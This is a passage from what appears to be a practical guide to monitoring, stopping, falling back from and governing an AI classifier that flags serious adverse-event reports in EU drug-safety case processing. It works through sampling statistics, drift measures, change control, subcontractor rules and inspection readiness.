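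The sample also gives an estimate of sensitivity. If it contains 7 misses, the roughly 6,000 reports cleared that month probably contain about 84. Assessors will have confirmed about 1,580 serious reports in the same month, so the model found about 1,580 of 1,664 serious reports, or 95%.

Daily sampling is better than sampling at the end of the month. The total reading is the same, at about 16 reports a day, and a miss that a reviewer finds within a few days can still reach the regulator before the 15-day deadline. This helps only with the misses that fall in the sample, about one in 12.

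These figures are based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every serious report they read. If they catch only 70%, as in the laboratory search for rare targets, the chance of detecting the fall in the first month drops from 81% to 52%. The company can measure how many they catch by planting a few old serious reports in each sample, with a hidden marker so that they don't enter the database twice. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted reports, the true number of misses in the sample is probably about 1.4 times what they recorded. Planted reports also make serious cases less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert. CIOMS suggests similar training, in which staff practise on simulated errors. Bryant argues in *Why AI Is Changing What Good Validation Looks Like* that a reviewer is evidence of oversight only if the company tracks the reviewer's performance. The company should also mix in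 some reports that the model labelled serious and hide all the labels, so that reviewers cannot assume the answer is "non-serious".

### Control charts and running totals

A control chart plots a figure such as the monthly number of misses against its usual average, with a limit that ordinary variation should rarely cross. The limit is normally three standard deviations above the average. For rare events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. Here the average is 1.4 misses a month, so the standard deviation is about 1.2 and the limit is just under five. Five misses in a month would therefore trigger an alarm, as in the table. The textbook false alarm rate is about 0.13% a month on each side of the average, but that assumes a bell-shaped distribution. With an average this low, the distribution is lopsided and the real rate is about ten times higher.

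A control chart judges each month separately, so it is slow to catch small falls. If sensitivity slips to 98%, the misses double to 400 a year, but the monthly sample reaches five only about 15% of the time. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward from month to month. The company picks a reference value between the good and bad averages, here two misses a month. Each month it adds the number of misses to the running total and subtracts two. If the total falls below zero, it starts again from zero. In symbols, with *x* for this month's misses:

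new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *x* − 2)

Suppose the samples contain 3, 4 and 3 misses in successive months. None of these counts would set off the monthly alarm. But the running total, which adds each month's misses and subtracts two, goes 1, 3, 4, so an alarm set at four would go off in the third month. When the model is working properly, misses average 1.4 a month, less than the two subtracted, so the total keeps falling back to zero.

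The table compares the average wait for an alarm under the two rules, with samples of 500 and the running total starting at zero.

| Sensitivity | Average misses per sample | Monthly alarm at 5 | Running total alarm at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (no change) | 1.4 | 74 months | 79 months |
| 98% | 2.8 | 6.8 months | 5.3 months |
| 97% | 4.1 | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 95% | 6.8 | 1.2 months | 1.4 months |

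For about the same number of false alarms, the running total detects a small fall six weeks earlier but a large one slightly later. Six weeks at 98% means about 25 extra misses, so detecting the small fall earlier is a modest gain for a few minutes of arithmetic a month. A company could use both rules if it accepts somewhat more false alarms.

Neither rule determines how large a fall in performance matters. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that a company fix a tolerance in advance and test whether performance has dropped by more than that. The example company accepted its model on evidence that it missed fewer than 2% of serious reports. If the company still regards catching 98% as good enough, an alarm at five misses a month would sound too often, because a model that catches exactly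 98% would set it off about one month in seven. An alarm at seven misses would sound in only 2.3% of such months, but it would detect a fall to 95% in the first month only 53% of the time. The company could treat five misses as a reason to read more reports and seven as a breach of its limit.

False alarms also become more common as the number of charts grows. If the company kept separate charts for 20 medicines or languages, each with a 1.4% false alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm in about a quarter of months. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms across many monitors at once. A simpler remedy is to raise the alarm level on the smaller charts and accept slower detection there.

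### Measuring changes in the inputs

Reading samples is slow and expensive, so companies also watch figures that need no human label. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, separates significance tests, which ask whether new data differ from reference data beyond a set criterion, from distance measures, which put a number on how far apart they are. A widely used distance measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. The company sorts reports into categories and compares each category's share now (*a*) with its share in the reference period (*e*):

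PSI = sum over all categories of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

Suppose 50% of the test reports came by email, 40% by phone and 10% through the company's app, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

- Email: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50) = 0.022
- Phone: (0.30 − 0.40) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.40) = 0.029
- App: (0.30 − 0.10) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.10) = 0.220

The total is 0.271. By a common rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 counts as a large shift, so the company should check how the model handles messages from the app.

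The index has serious weaknesses for drug safety. It is based on shares of reports, so it barely changes when a small but important group grows. If a new cancer drug goes from 0.1% of reports to 1%, the index for products rises by about 0.02, which counts as stable. Yet 1% is 1,000 reports a year on a medicine that the model may handle badly. A category with no reports in the reference period also makes the formula divide by zero. Analysts usually substitute a small number, and the result then depends on the number they choose.

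Small samples cause the opposite problem, false alarms. If a country sends 30 reports a month through five equally common channels, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.13, which counts as a shift under the rule of thumb.

The most important limitation is that the index measures change only in the reports. If a supplier replaces the model without notice, the reports stay the same and the index stays at zero. It also stays at zero during what Dolin and colleagues call concept drift, when the inputs look the same but the right answer for them has changed. For example, regulators might decide that a reaction companies had treated as minor is medically important. Patients would still describe it in the same words, and the model would keep labelling it non-serious.

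An index based on categories can also miss a change in what people write about. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* lists comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, as a way to detect such changes. GSK's filter for incoming documents used the same idea and separated genuine case reports from other texts only moderately well, so a company should expect at best a rough warning from this method.

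### Watching the labels

The share of reports that the model labels serious takes no extra work to calculate, but it is a weak sign of trouble. A fall in sensitivity from 99% to 95% would cut the roughly 2,320 serious labels a month by about 67. The monthly total typically varies by about 40 through chance alone, and a seasonal change in the mix of reports could move it further.

The figure becomes more useful when the company breaks it down. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes giving each hospital that uses a clinical model its own monitoring program, which tests that site's data for drift. The system then uses detections across sites to judge how severe the drift is and whom to notify. The study tested the idea in simulation, but the example company could apply it to countries or mailboxes. A change in one mailbox would suggest a local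 cause, such as a broken link or a new form. If every mailbox changed in the same week, the company should suspect the model.

To detect silent updates, the company can run the model every week on the same 600 serious reports with known labels. Model A would miss about six. If an update raised the miss rate to 4%, the model would miss about 24, and staff would know within days. Since the reports never change, a shift in the model's labels can only come from the model, the software around it or the model's randomness. Staff can estimate the randomness by running the set several times in the first week. The test does not measure performance on new medicines or new channels, because the stored reports predate them.

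A second model that reads every report the tool has cleared could monitor the tool over time as well as check individual reports. CIOMS mentions running an independent model alongside the main one, either once or continuously, to assist human oversight. The rate at which the two models disagree can be calculated every day across all of these reports. A sudden rise would show that one of the models had changed or that a new kind of report was arriving. A steady rate is less informative, because both models may be wrong about the same reports.

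### Sampling more where the risk is higher

With a purely random sample, reviewers spend most of their time on old, familiar medicines. If a new medicine accounts for 120 of the 6,000 or so reports cleared in a month, a random sample of 500 will include about ten of them. Even if the model wrongly cleared 5% of the 120, the sample would include one of these errors only about every second month. Reading all 120 would take 20 hours and find about six errors.

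CIOMS says that each time an AI system changes, reviewers should give priority to samples that test the change. It also says companies should target high-risk areas just after launch. If the translation assistant's team moves to sampling, it expects to adjust the sample size by language. The example company might also sample reports on medicines launched in the past two years, reports from any channel opened since the last test, and reports that the model scored just under the threshold.

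When reviewers check a larger share of some reports than others, the overall miss rate should weight each miss by the number of reports it represents. Suppose that in one month reviewers read all 120 reports on the new medicine and find six misses, then read 400 of the other 5,900 and find one. Dividing seven misses by 520 reports gives 1.3%, which would wrongly suggest the disastrous fall to 95% sensitivity. But each of the 400 reports represents about 15, so the one miss found among them counts as about 15. The estimated total is 21 misses among 6,020 reports, or 0.35%, which is only slightly worse than normal. The model has a problem with reports on the new medicine but probably not with the other reports.

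The company should keep the random part of the sample large enough to detect problems by itself, because targeted reading finds only the problems someone has thought to look for. It should base its alarm levels on the random part alone.

### Errors that surface later

The company will learn of some of the tool's misses without sampling. Weeks after a patient calls, her doctor may write to the company and mention a night in hospital that the tool did not record. A regulator may ask why the company never submitted a case that a hospital had reported directly to the regulator, or a journal may publish a case that the company had filed as non-serious.

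Whenever a cleared report later turns out to be serious, someone should check the original message. If it mentioned what made the case serious, such as a hospital stay, the model missed it. Otherwise, the label was correct based on the information available at the time, and the case is not evidence of a model error.

If follow-up information revealed one miss in ten, the company would learn of 20 a year, slightly more than the 17 it would find by reading 6,000 sampled reports. But this count is an unreliable measure of how many reports the tool misses. Staff mostly ask for further details on cases they think are serious, so a wrongly cleared report is less likely than others to receive any follow-up. Doctors also write back more often than patients do. A year with no such discoveries may only mean that nobody sent more information.

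These late discoveries are more useful as clues to other missed cases. If the model missed the phrase "they kept me in until the morning", staff can search the reports it cleared for that phrase and its variants, and may quickly find more missed cases. The call handler or local office that notices the contradiction needs an easy way to report it. CIOMS asks for a simple route for reporting anomalies, with prompt handling and, ideally, an acknowledgement to the person who raised the problem.

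### Indicators and reviews

CIOMS wants companies to define their performance indicators in the testing and validation plan, before the tool goes live. It then describes two phases of monitoring. In "hyper-care", just after launch or a change, staff watch the system intensively. A fault in an AI model may have no immediate fix, whereas ordinary software can often be repaired quickly at this stage, so the company may need to bring back human review in the meantime. In routine use, the company follows trends in the indicators. A governance body, which should include safety staff, AI specialists and other affected groups, decides when the tool is ready for routine use and can then hand monitoring over to the process owner.

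The company must also review its whole approach to the tool's risks at preset intervals and whenever performance declines. CIOMS sets no sample sizes or alarm levels. The figures below are invented, but the example company's plan would need equally specific ones.

| Indicator | How often | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in 500 random cleared reports | Monthly | Five (read more), seven (limit breached) |
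| Running total of misses above two a month | Monthly | Four |
| Cleared report that mentions a death | Daily | One |
| Planted serious reports that reviewers find | Quarterly | Below 80% |
| Misses among 600 stored serious reports | Weekly | More than 12 |
| Serious labels that assessors reverse | Monthly | Above 35% (29% is normal) |
| Reports received from each mailbox | Daily | Below the usual range |
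| PSI for channel, language and product | Monthly | Above 0.25 |
| Reports without a usable answer | Daily | Twice the usual share |

Only the first four rows measure or estimate what people miss among the cleared reports or in the sample taken from them. The others are quicker and cost less, but any of them can show no change while the model misses more reports. A manager who has time for only one number should look at the one in the first row.

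### Published results

There is very little published experience to compare these figures with. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their paper covers predictive models, not generative ones, but their tests should also work for a language model that only classifies, because a seriousness label is either right or wrong.

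CIOMS reports that system administrators continuously monitor the duplicate detector at the regulator with 28 million reports, and that the regulator plans periodic audits. The regulator might also use the groups of reports that reviewers open during case series work as a small check, though these are not a random sample because reviewers open them when a medicine already looks suspicious. CIOMS gives no error rates from live use.

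Monitoring the tool that merges duplicate reports should be easier than monitoring a seriousness classifier. A wrong merge is more harmful than a missed duplicate, and every wrong merge is among the reports the software has flagged, so reading a random sample of flagged groups measures the error directly. If 10% of the merges were wrong, a sample of 100 groups would show about ten. CIOMS notes that a random sample of what a model highlights gives its precision but doesn't measure what it missed. The example company has to look for its classifier's errors among the reports the model did not highlight, so it must read many of them.

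The translation assistant has the longest monitoring record of the CIOMS use cases. The team regularly recalculates its BLEU scores, and the drug company checks a sample of the finished cases after the vendor's full review. The low correction rate comes from that full review, so if the team switched to reviewing only samples, the record would end unless reviewers kept counting corrections in the same way.

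### When to sample less

CIOMS accepts that a company may gradually cut its human checks as good results accumulate. Bryant, who works for the drug safety software company ArisGlobal, suggests that a company could reasonably check only the AI's low-confidence extractions after twelve consecutive months of dependable results. Bryant notes that regulators have not confirmed they would accept this. ArisGlobal has a commercial interest in whether they do.

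Twelve months of monitoring is a poor measure of evidence because it ignores how many reports people read. A company that sampled 50 cleared reports a month would have read 600 in that time, and would expect fewer than two misses from a model that was working properly. The example company would have read 6,000. If it found 17 misses, the true number of misses for the year would probably be between about 120 and 330. That would put sensitivity between 98.4% and 99.4%, which is enough to show that the model is still within its 2% limit on misses.

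The company could then consider halving the monthly sample to 250, which would save about 42 hours of reading a month. With an alarm at three misses, the false alarm rate would rise to 3.3%, and the chance of detecting a fall to 95% in the first month would drop from 81% to 67%. Each extra month that such a fall went unnoticed would mean about 67 more missed serious reports, so whether to halve the sample depends on how likely the company thinks a large fall is.

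Evidence also applies only to the version of the model that produced it. Bryant writes that trust in a system must be re-established with every new version and update. If the supplier replaces its model every six months, the example company would never collect twelve months of results on one version, so it should plan to return to the larger sample after each replacement.

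## Stopping the tool, falling back and changing the model

Suppose the example company's May sample contains seven misses, which breaches its limit. A model that still caught 99% of serious reports would produce such a sample less than once in 1,000 months, so sensitivity has probably fallen to about 95%, though nobody yet knows why.

The company should stop relying on the tool before it knows whether an alarm is real. At 95%, the classifier puts about 2.7 serious reports a day in the wrong queue. Reading every report instead takes about 30 extra hours a day, so a false alarm that lasts three days wastes about 90 hours.

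### Containing the fault

Staff can stop unchecked outputs without switching off the model. The model can go on labelling reports while a software setting sends those it labels non-serious to assessors instead of straight into the database. CIOMS gives a very similar example, in which a tool for detecting seriousness misses serious cases and staff could review every case it classed as non-serious until they have understood and dealt with the fault.

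CIOMS also wants measures in place to intervene in an AI system or disable it. At the example company, someone on every shift should be able to change the setting without calling a meeting. Staff should then copy the logs, settings and version numbers before anyone tries to fix the tool. They should also hold back any cleared reports that have not yet gone to a regulator. Most of those reports have a 90-day deadline, so a pause of a few days does little harm.

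### Who reads the extra reports

Full review raises the number of reports people read from about 27,800 to 100,000 a year. The monthly sample stops because people are now reading every report, which frees some time.

| | Normal running | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Reports read a year | 27,800, plus 6,000 sampled | 100,000 |
| Reports read a day | 93 | 274 |
| Hours of reading a day | 15 | 46 |
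| Full-time readers | 3.6 | 10.5 |

The company therefore needs about seven more readers, and their start date matters as much as their number. If they start two weeks after the stop and everyone reads reports in order of arrival, each report will wait about nine days for its first reading. That leaves less than six days for data entry, medical assessment and submission of a serious case. If they start after three weeks, the wait will be 14 days and most reports of serious cases will be late. Seven extra readers would only keep pace with new reports, so the company would need overtime to clear the backlog.

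Sorting the queue protects the deadlines better than reading reports in order of arrival. Even at 95% sensitivity, the faulty model labels about 74 reports a day as serious, and these include 19 of every 20 that really are. The existing staff can read those first, while the other 2.7 serious reports a day wait with the rest. If the model is down, staff can sort the reports by searching for words such as "hospital" and "died". In the earlier example, nine in ten serious reports contained such a word. If one in ten non-serious reports does too, the search picks out about 71 reports a day and leaves five or six serious ones in the slower pile. A company that switched off a model at 95% and relied on the word search would therefore delay about twice as many serious reports as one that kept the model for sorting.

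The extra readers could be safety staff in other roles or a contractor on a retainer. Staff in other roles need regular practice on case reports, and somebody has to decide in advance which of their normal work will stop. A contractor may be unavailable when needed, because a fault in a widely used model would send several drug companies to the same contractor in the same week. A pandemic surge would be even harder to cover, because at 300,000 reports a year, full review takes 137 hours a day and needs more than 30 full-time readers. A surge is also one of the more likely causes of a fault.

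CIOMS says companies should include AI components, especially those in critical processes, in their business continuity plan so that the safety system still meets its legal duties when the AI fails. EMA's guideline on pharmacovigilance quality systems has a section on critical processes and business continuity, so the company should already have a plan that it can add the classifier to. It should also rehearse the plan. A two-day drill once a year would take about 60 hours of staff time and show whether the setting works and whether the extra readers can still log in.

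### Finding the cause

The quickest test is to run the 600 stored serious reports again. If the tool misses about 30 instead of the usual six, the cause is probably the model or its software. If it still misses about six, staff should look for a new medicine, form or mailbox.

Seven misses are too few to show a pattern, but assessors will soon find more under full review, up to 19 a week at 95% sensitivity. If nearly all of the misses came through the company's app, the team could limit full review to the app, provided that a large sample from the other channels looked normal.

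### Going back over earlier reports

The CIOMS example does not specify whether staff should also review cases that the tool cleared before the alarm. They should, because those cases include the serious reports that are already late or will soon be late.

The company first has to decide how far back to go. If April's sample contained two misses, sensitivity was probably not as low as 95% for the whole month, because at that level a sample would contain two or fewer misses only about 3% of the time. At 97% sensitivity, it would do so more than one month in five. A log of when a supplier changed the model gives a much firmer starting date.

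The model cleared about 6,000 reports in May, and reading them would take 1,000 hours on top of full review. Staff should begin with the 3,000 or so that arrived in the past 15 days. These probably include about 41 serious reports that the company can still submit on time, and each day of delay makes nearly three of them late. For older reports, staff can run the last good version of the model on them and start with the ones it labels serious.

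A serious report that is already past its deadline should go to the regulator at once, with its original receipt date. Entering the date of discovery instead would make the record false. If the company has already submitted the case as non-serious, it should send a correction under the same case number. EU law requires the company's quality system to include processes to avoid duplicate submissions, and a hurried batch of corrections could easily create duplicates. Analysts should then repeat the statistical screens for every medicine that has gained serious reports.

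Other tools leave different errors to undo. A company that stops a faulty duplicate detector has to separate the reports it wrongly merged. If a tool has dismissed signals, people have to reopen each one, starting with those for the most widely used medicines.

### Telling the regulator

The main EU rule on recording such failures is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), which amended the rules on pharmacovigilance systems and has applied in full since 12 February 2026. A company must document any major or critical deviation from its pharmacovigilance procedures, along with its impact and how the company managed it, in its pharmacovigilance system master file, the document that describes its safety system. The entry stays there until the company has resolved the deviation. According to Sidley's *Adapting to Change Key Compliance Risks Under the Revised EU Pharmacovigilance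 Rules*, the old rule covered every deviation, however small.

The Regulation does not mention AI, and the amendment does not define "major" or "critical". Dozens of late serious reports would probably count as at least a major deviation. It is less clear what counts as a deviation when a tool's errors stay within the expected range. If the company's procedure allows the classifier to miss up to 2% of serious reports, a miss rate of 1.5% complies with the procedure, although each late report still breaches the reporting rules. The company should write its limit into the procedure so that staff know when a run of misses becomes a deviation.

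The Regulation creates no duty to notify a regulator of a software fault, even when the company records it as a deviation. Regulators will receive the late cases anyway, so it would be sensible for the company to explain them before an inspector asks. If the cases reveal something that could change the balance of a medicine's benefits and risks, the company has to tell regulators immediately under the ordinary rules on medicines.

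### Repairing or retiring the tool

If a supplier's update caused the fault and the old version is still available, the company can go back to it. Once the old version has passed the stored tests again, use without human review could resume within days, with heavier sampling for the first few weeks.

Retraining takes much longer. CIOMS suggests retraining on recent or difficult examples, and two weeks of full review would supply up to 38 reports that the classifier missed. The team must test the repaired model on different reports, which it can do by running the model silently on new ones while the faulty version goes on sorting the queue. Under the launch conditions, the silent run takes about eight weeks, and the stage in which staff confirm every label takes about eight more. People would read every report for at least 16 weeks, adding a net total of about 3,300 hours of work.

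CIOMS also asks companies to document the criteria for bringing an AI system back into use. For the example company, these could be that:

- the team has found the cause and can reproduce the fault
- the repaired version has passed the same tests as a new tool
- staff have gone back over the affected reports and submitted the late ones.

Good test results alone would be a weak reason to restart, because the faulty version passed its tests too.

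CIOMS advises retiring a system when the remedies look inefficient or costly. The classifier saves about 11,000 hours of reading a year. A fault that needs retraining would add back about 4,300 hours, counting 16 weeks without the classifier and a month of earlier reports to check. Two such faults in a year would cancel nearly four-fifths of the saving, and three would take more hours than the classifier saves. The company could still use the classifier to sort the queue, where a miss would only delay the reading of a report.

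### Changing the model

According to CIOMS, any change to an AI system must go through the same governance as the first deployment. A workable reading is that somebody assesses and records every change, and the amount of testing depends on which labels the change could affect. A literal reading would mean months of testing even for correcting a typo in the model's instructions. The tests in the table are suggestions.

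| Change | What it could affect | Test before unchecked use |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the assessors' screen | No labels | Ordinary software test |
| Wording of the model's instructions, or its threshold | Any label | Stored reports, then reports nobody used when adjusting the tool |
| Supplier's new model | Any label | The same, then a silent run on 3,000 serious reports |
| New language or reporting channel | Labels for those reports | People read every report until they have seen 299 serious ones with no misses |
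| New edition of MedDRA | Codes, and any word list based on them | Stored reports that contain the changed terms |
| New rule on what counts as serious | The right answers | Relabel the stored reports, then test as for new instructions |

The 600 stored reports are a poor test of a change if the company uses nothing else. All of them are serious, so a version that labelled every report serious would pass perfectly and double or triple the assessors' work. The stored set needs non-serious reports too. It also loses value each time the team adjusts the instructions until the model passes, because the model then fits those particular reports. (CIOMS suggests that companies might also borrow the change control plans that regulators accept for medical devices, in which a developer sets out future changes and their tests in advance.)

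The company should freeze the model, instructions, threshold, randomness setting, word lists and the software that reads scanned forms together under one version number, because changing any of them can alter a label. CIOMS advises keeping the AI system's version control separate from the surrounding software's, and recording the versions of outside components. The log should store each label with its version number and the exact text the model received, so that staff can list every report that a faulty version handled. The stored label is also the only proof of the model's original answer, because a rerun may give a different one.

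Many suppliers let customers request a dated version of a model instead of whichever one is current. The example company should do this, and its contract should require at least three months' notice before the supplier withdraws a version. That leaves time for an eight-week silent run of the replacement while the old version keeps working.

Testing a replacement takes less reading than testing the original did. Assessors already read every report the old version labels serious, so in eight weeks they will confirm about 2,970 of the 3,000 serious reports. The company can count how many of those the new version would have cleared, and have people read any report that only the new version labels serious. Nobody reads the reports both versions clear, except in the monthly sample, so the test could miss errors that the two versions share.

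If a supplier will not hold back its updates, the company has little basis for using the model without human review, because it cannot know which version its evidence applies to. It could instead run a downloadable model on its own servers, where only its staff can change it.

### How the EU's subcontracting rules reach an AI supplier

Regulation 2025/1466 also tightened the rules on third parties that do pharmacovigilance work for a company. A subcontract must describe each party's role and responsibilities, any exchange of safety data, and the arrangements for audits and inspections. The third party must agree to audits by or on behalf of the company and to inspections by regulators. It may not subcontract the work further without the company's written consent, and the contract terms apply to every further subcontractor.

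The company must audit its subcontractors according to the risk of the work they do, and regulators may inspect them even if the contract does not provide for it. EMA and the national regulators added the inspection rule to their guideline in September 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *Euro Roundup*. Under the revised guideline, inspectors decide case by case whether a remote inspection is enough, and may use one when a key site is outside the EU, where many AI suppliers are based.

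Whether an AI supplier counts as a subcontractor is open to interpretation. A firm that processes case reports on the drug company's behalf clearly does, whether or not it uses AI. This is less clear for a software vendor whose product labels the reports, and least clear for the developer of a general-purpose model that the vendor uses. The developer could argue that it supplies a tool, as a database maker does, and that the drug company does the pharmacovigilance. That argument is stronger when an assessor reads every label than when the model does the triage without review, possibly on the developer's own servers.

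The purpose of the change favours a broad reading. *Updates to the EU Pharmacovigilance Rules*, a legal article on Mondaq, interprets the change as a response to the fact that inspectors cannot inspect every vendor and subcontractor. Under the broad reading, a software vendor would need the drug company's written consent before sending case reports to another developer's model. This would give the drug company some control over changes of supplier, but probably not over updates to a model it had already approved.

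Official guidance has not settled which third parties count as subcontractors or how far a company must audit each of them. EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) cover only signals and the monitoring of EudraVigilance. In February 2026 EMA promised on its *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page to update the wider guidance in later revisions. Sidley sees uncertainty on both questions and expects some providers to resist direct audits. The Regulation also requires audits at regular intervals without defining "regular", according to Mondaq's *Update to the Pharmacovigilance Legislative Framework*.

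The safer course is to treat any supplier whose model works without human review as a subcontractor. A large AI developer may refuse an audit by one customer among thousands. Because the Regulation allows audits "on behalf of" companies, several drug companies could probably share one auditor. If the developer refuses that too, a drug company could have its software vendor use a model that the vendor hosts itself, so that the auditor needs access only to the vendor.

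## What the written plan contains and who answers for it

The people who have to stop the classifier, or defend it to an inspector, may not be the people who launched it. They will need a written plan, and CIOMS lists five components to document:

- the risk assessment
- the testing plan, with performance indicators, acceptance criteria and results
- the planned safeguards, including human oversight, the criteria for increasing or reducing checks, and monitoring after launch
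- the schedule for reassessing and updating the strategy
- the business continuity plan.

The example company already has most of this. It has rated the risk of the non-serious label as high and set a limit of 45 misses in 3,000 serious reports for the silent run. It also has alarm levels for its monthly samples and a way to return to full review. It should also record, among the safeguards, why nobody reads the cleared reports, because CIOMS expects a risk assessment to support that choice. The reassessment schedule is the easiest part to leave vague because CIOMS does not set an interval. The company could commit to a review every year and after every breach of its limit, new version of the model or launch of a medicine.

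### The governance grid

CIOMS also offers a grid for recording decisions over a tool's life, with a row for each of the seven principles in its report and a column for each of five phases. In each of the 35 cells, the company records what it did or points to the relevant procedure, log file or accountable person. The table shortens the CIOMS entries.

| Principle | Requirements | Development | Sign-off before launch | Hyper-care after launch | Routine use |
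|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based approach | Assess risks in theory | Plan safeguards | Reassess using test results | Watch high-risk areas closely | Monitor, for example for drift |
| Human oversight | Involve the right experts | Define oversight and plan training | Adjust oversight and train staff | Intervene intensively where needed | Carry out routine checks |
| Validity and robustness | Specify the use, reference standard and benchmarks | Train and validate the model | Evaluate performance | Monitor performance | Evaluate at intervals |
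| Transparency | Tell the developer what is needed | Obtain details and limits of the model | Obtain full test results | Share deviations | Disclose the use of AI to users and regulators |
| Data privacy | Identify personal data and the laws that apply | Select training data with privacy in mind | Protect the test set | Watch for privacy deviations | Find and fix privacy problems |
| Fairness and equity | Define acceptable uses | Avoid biased or inadequate data | Check for unfair bias | Watch for poorly represented groups | Keep monitoring those groups |
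| Governance and accountability | Fit the tool into the safety system | Agree indicators | Refine indicators | Approve safeguards | Move oversight into the quality system |

The grid covers privacy, which the five components do not mention. The example company's classifier processes messages about people's health, and if a supplier hosts the model, those messages leave the company. The company should first remove names and contact details, which aren't needed to judge seriousness. That may not be enough, because CIOMS warns that generative AI could help re-identify patients. A date, a street in Lyon and an unusual illness might together identify a woman even after the company removed her name.

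A company can also use the grid before it buys a tool by asking the vendor to fill it in. Blank cells would show what the vendor cannot document. A full grid is weaker evidence, because the procedures it lists may be poor.

### Who answers for what

The company answers to regulators for the tool's errors. CIOMS places accountability with the organisation that owns and operates an AI system and adds that the system itself cannot be held accountable.

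CIOMS recommends that the company set up a governance body that names an accountable person for each phase. It says this body should be independent of the business case for the tool, but also that the project's managers or sponsors should be members so that oversight gets enough money and staff. To reconcile these recommendations, the company could let the sponsor attend and argue for resources, but not vote on whether to stop or restart the tool.

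EU law requires every marketing authorisation holder to have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the safety system. CIOMS expects a drug safety expert to become accountable for the tool's results at sign-off. At the example company, the head of case processing could be accountable for the daily results, while the qualified person approves the launch. The qualified person should also see every monthly sample and be able to stop the tool without the sponsor's consent.

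Quality assurance staff audit these arrangements. Under the European Commission's Regulation 2025/1466, auditors may not be directly involved in, or responsible for, the work they audit, so someone who helped choose the alarm levels cannot audit them later. CIOMS also wants these staff to learn how to validate AI systems. Without that knowledge, they could confirm that the monthly sample was taken but not that it was large enough.

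The supplier is accountable to the company for its duties under their contract, such as giving notice of a new model version. It may also have to deal with regulators directly. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's regulator, may inspect a drug safety service provider separately from the drug company, according to its *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)*. The agency expects contracts to make data, documents and support available during inspections. A supplier's failure to produce its logs would not excuse the drug company.

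### What an inspector can ask to see

For the EU, CIOMS considers the pharmacovigilance system master file the appropriate place to declare AI components. The file must already describe the computer systems that receive, record and report safety information, and include an assessment of their fitness for purpose. Its annex lists subcontracts, audits and any performance indicators. A regulator can request a copy at any time, and the company has seven days to send it.

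The amended rules require the master file to list the sites where the company collects and evaluates case reports. It is unclear whether a supplier's data centre counts as such a site when a model running there classifies reports as serious or non-serious. Listing it would take little effort. The full AI risk plan can stay outside the master file if the file refers to it and staff can produce it quickly.

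EU inspectors usually examine a company's whole safety system by picking a few medicines and tracing information about them through each process. If they picked the blood pressure tablet, they could follow the Lyon case from the call handler's French notes to EudraVigilance. The company would need to show the call date, the log entry for the model's label and the submission date. Inspectors could then ask for a list of every report the same model version had cleared.

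CIOMS expects inspectors to look at performance figures and governance as well. For each version in live use, it wants companies to document the source code, the model's architecture, the training and test sets, and the test results. A company that rents a general-purpose model cannot supply most of the information about code, architecture and data sets. It can supply its own instructions, threshold, test reports and results, and should state what the developer refused to disclose. CIOMS doesn't expect a record of every experiment, but it does expect reasons for any departure from the original plan. If the silent run missed 47 serious reports and managers launched the system anyway, an inspector should be able to find out who made that decision and why.

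Documents may matter more if inspectors visit less often. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, argues that AI and regulators' reliance on one another's work are making direct inspections less frequent, which favours companies whose documents need no explanation.

### Inspections so far

Little is public about how inspectors treat AI in drug safety. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance unravelled* (2024) reports that, as of April 2024, the agency's inspectors had not yet inspected such a system. EMA's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025) counts 59 inspections of companies with human medicines authorised for the whole EU. Of these, 52 took place at the site of the qualified person or the master file, and six at subcontractors, licensing partners or affiliates.

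EMA's medicines committee requested ten of the inspections, which produced 87 findings, 29 of them major and none critical. Twenty-two concerned the management and reporting of side effects, including major findings on submission, medical review, MedDRA coding and literature screening. Companies are now giving several of these tasks to AI, but the annual report mentions AI only as a topic inspectors discussed and does not attribute any finding to it.

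Inspectors seem to have started asking about AI by 2025. A conference programme, European Drug Safety & AI's *AI in Pharmacovigilance Inspections* (2026), lists a February talk by someone from the inspection team at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. The talk was to cover how 2025 inspections by EMA and AGES, the Austrian agency, scrutinised AI in case processing, chatbots, signal work and literature searches. The programme does not give the number of inspections or their results, so it is weak evidence of what inspectors will accept.

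The best-documented problem of 2026 was in companies' replies to inspectors. MHRA's *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026) describes replies, written with AI, that cited nonexistent MHRA guidance. One reply ran to more than 90 pages without addressing the faults inspectors had found. Another, about a serious fault affecting patient safety, took over 20 hours to review instead of about four. MHRA can reject such replies, treat the company as higher risk when planning inspections, or refer the company to the Inspection Action Group.

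The MHRA allows companies to draft with AI, provided that suitably experienced people review the text and someone with authority signs it. Companies don't have to disclose that they used AI, but inspectors look favourably on those that do. The same checks would suit the AI risk plan, because an invented reference in a plan for controlling a language model would damage the company's credibility.

### The plan for the example company

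The table applies to the classifier without a second model. The rating for reports the classifier misses comes from the FDA matrix, and the other ratings are judgements. A real plan would name a person and a deputy in the last column.

| Failure and cause | Effect | Rating | Guardrail | Monitoring | Alarm | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses serious reports with unusual wording | About 200 a year go to regulators late or never | High | Threshold fixed before the final test | 500 random cleared reports a month | Five misses; seven breach the limit | At five, read more; at seven, start full review and recheck earlier reports | Head of case processing |
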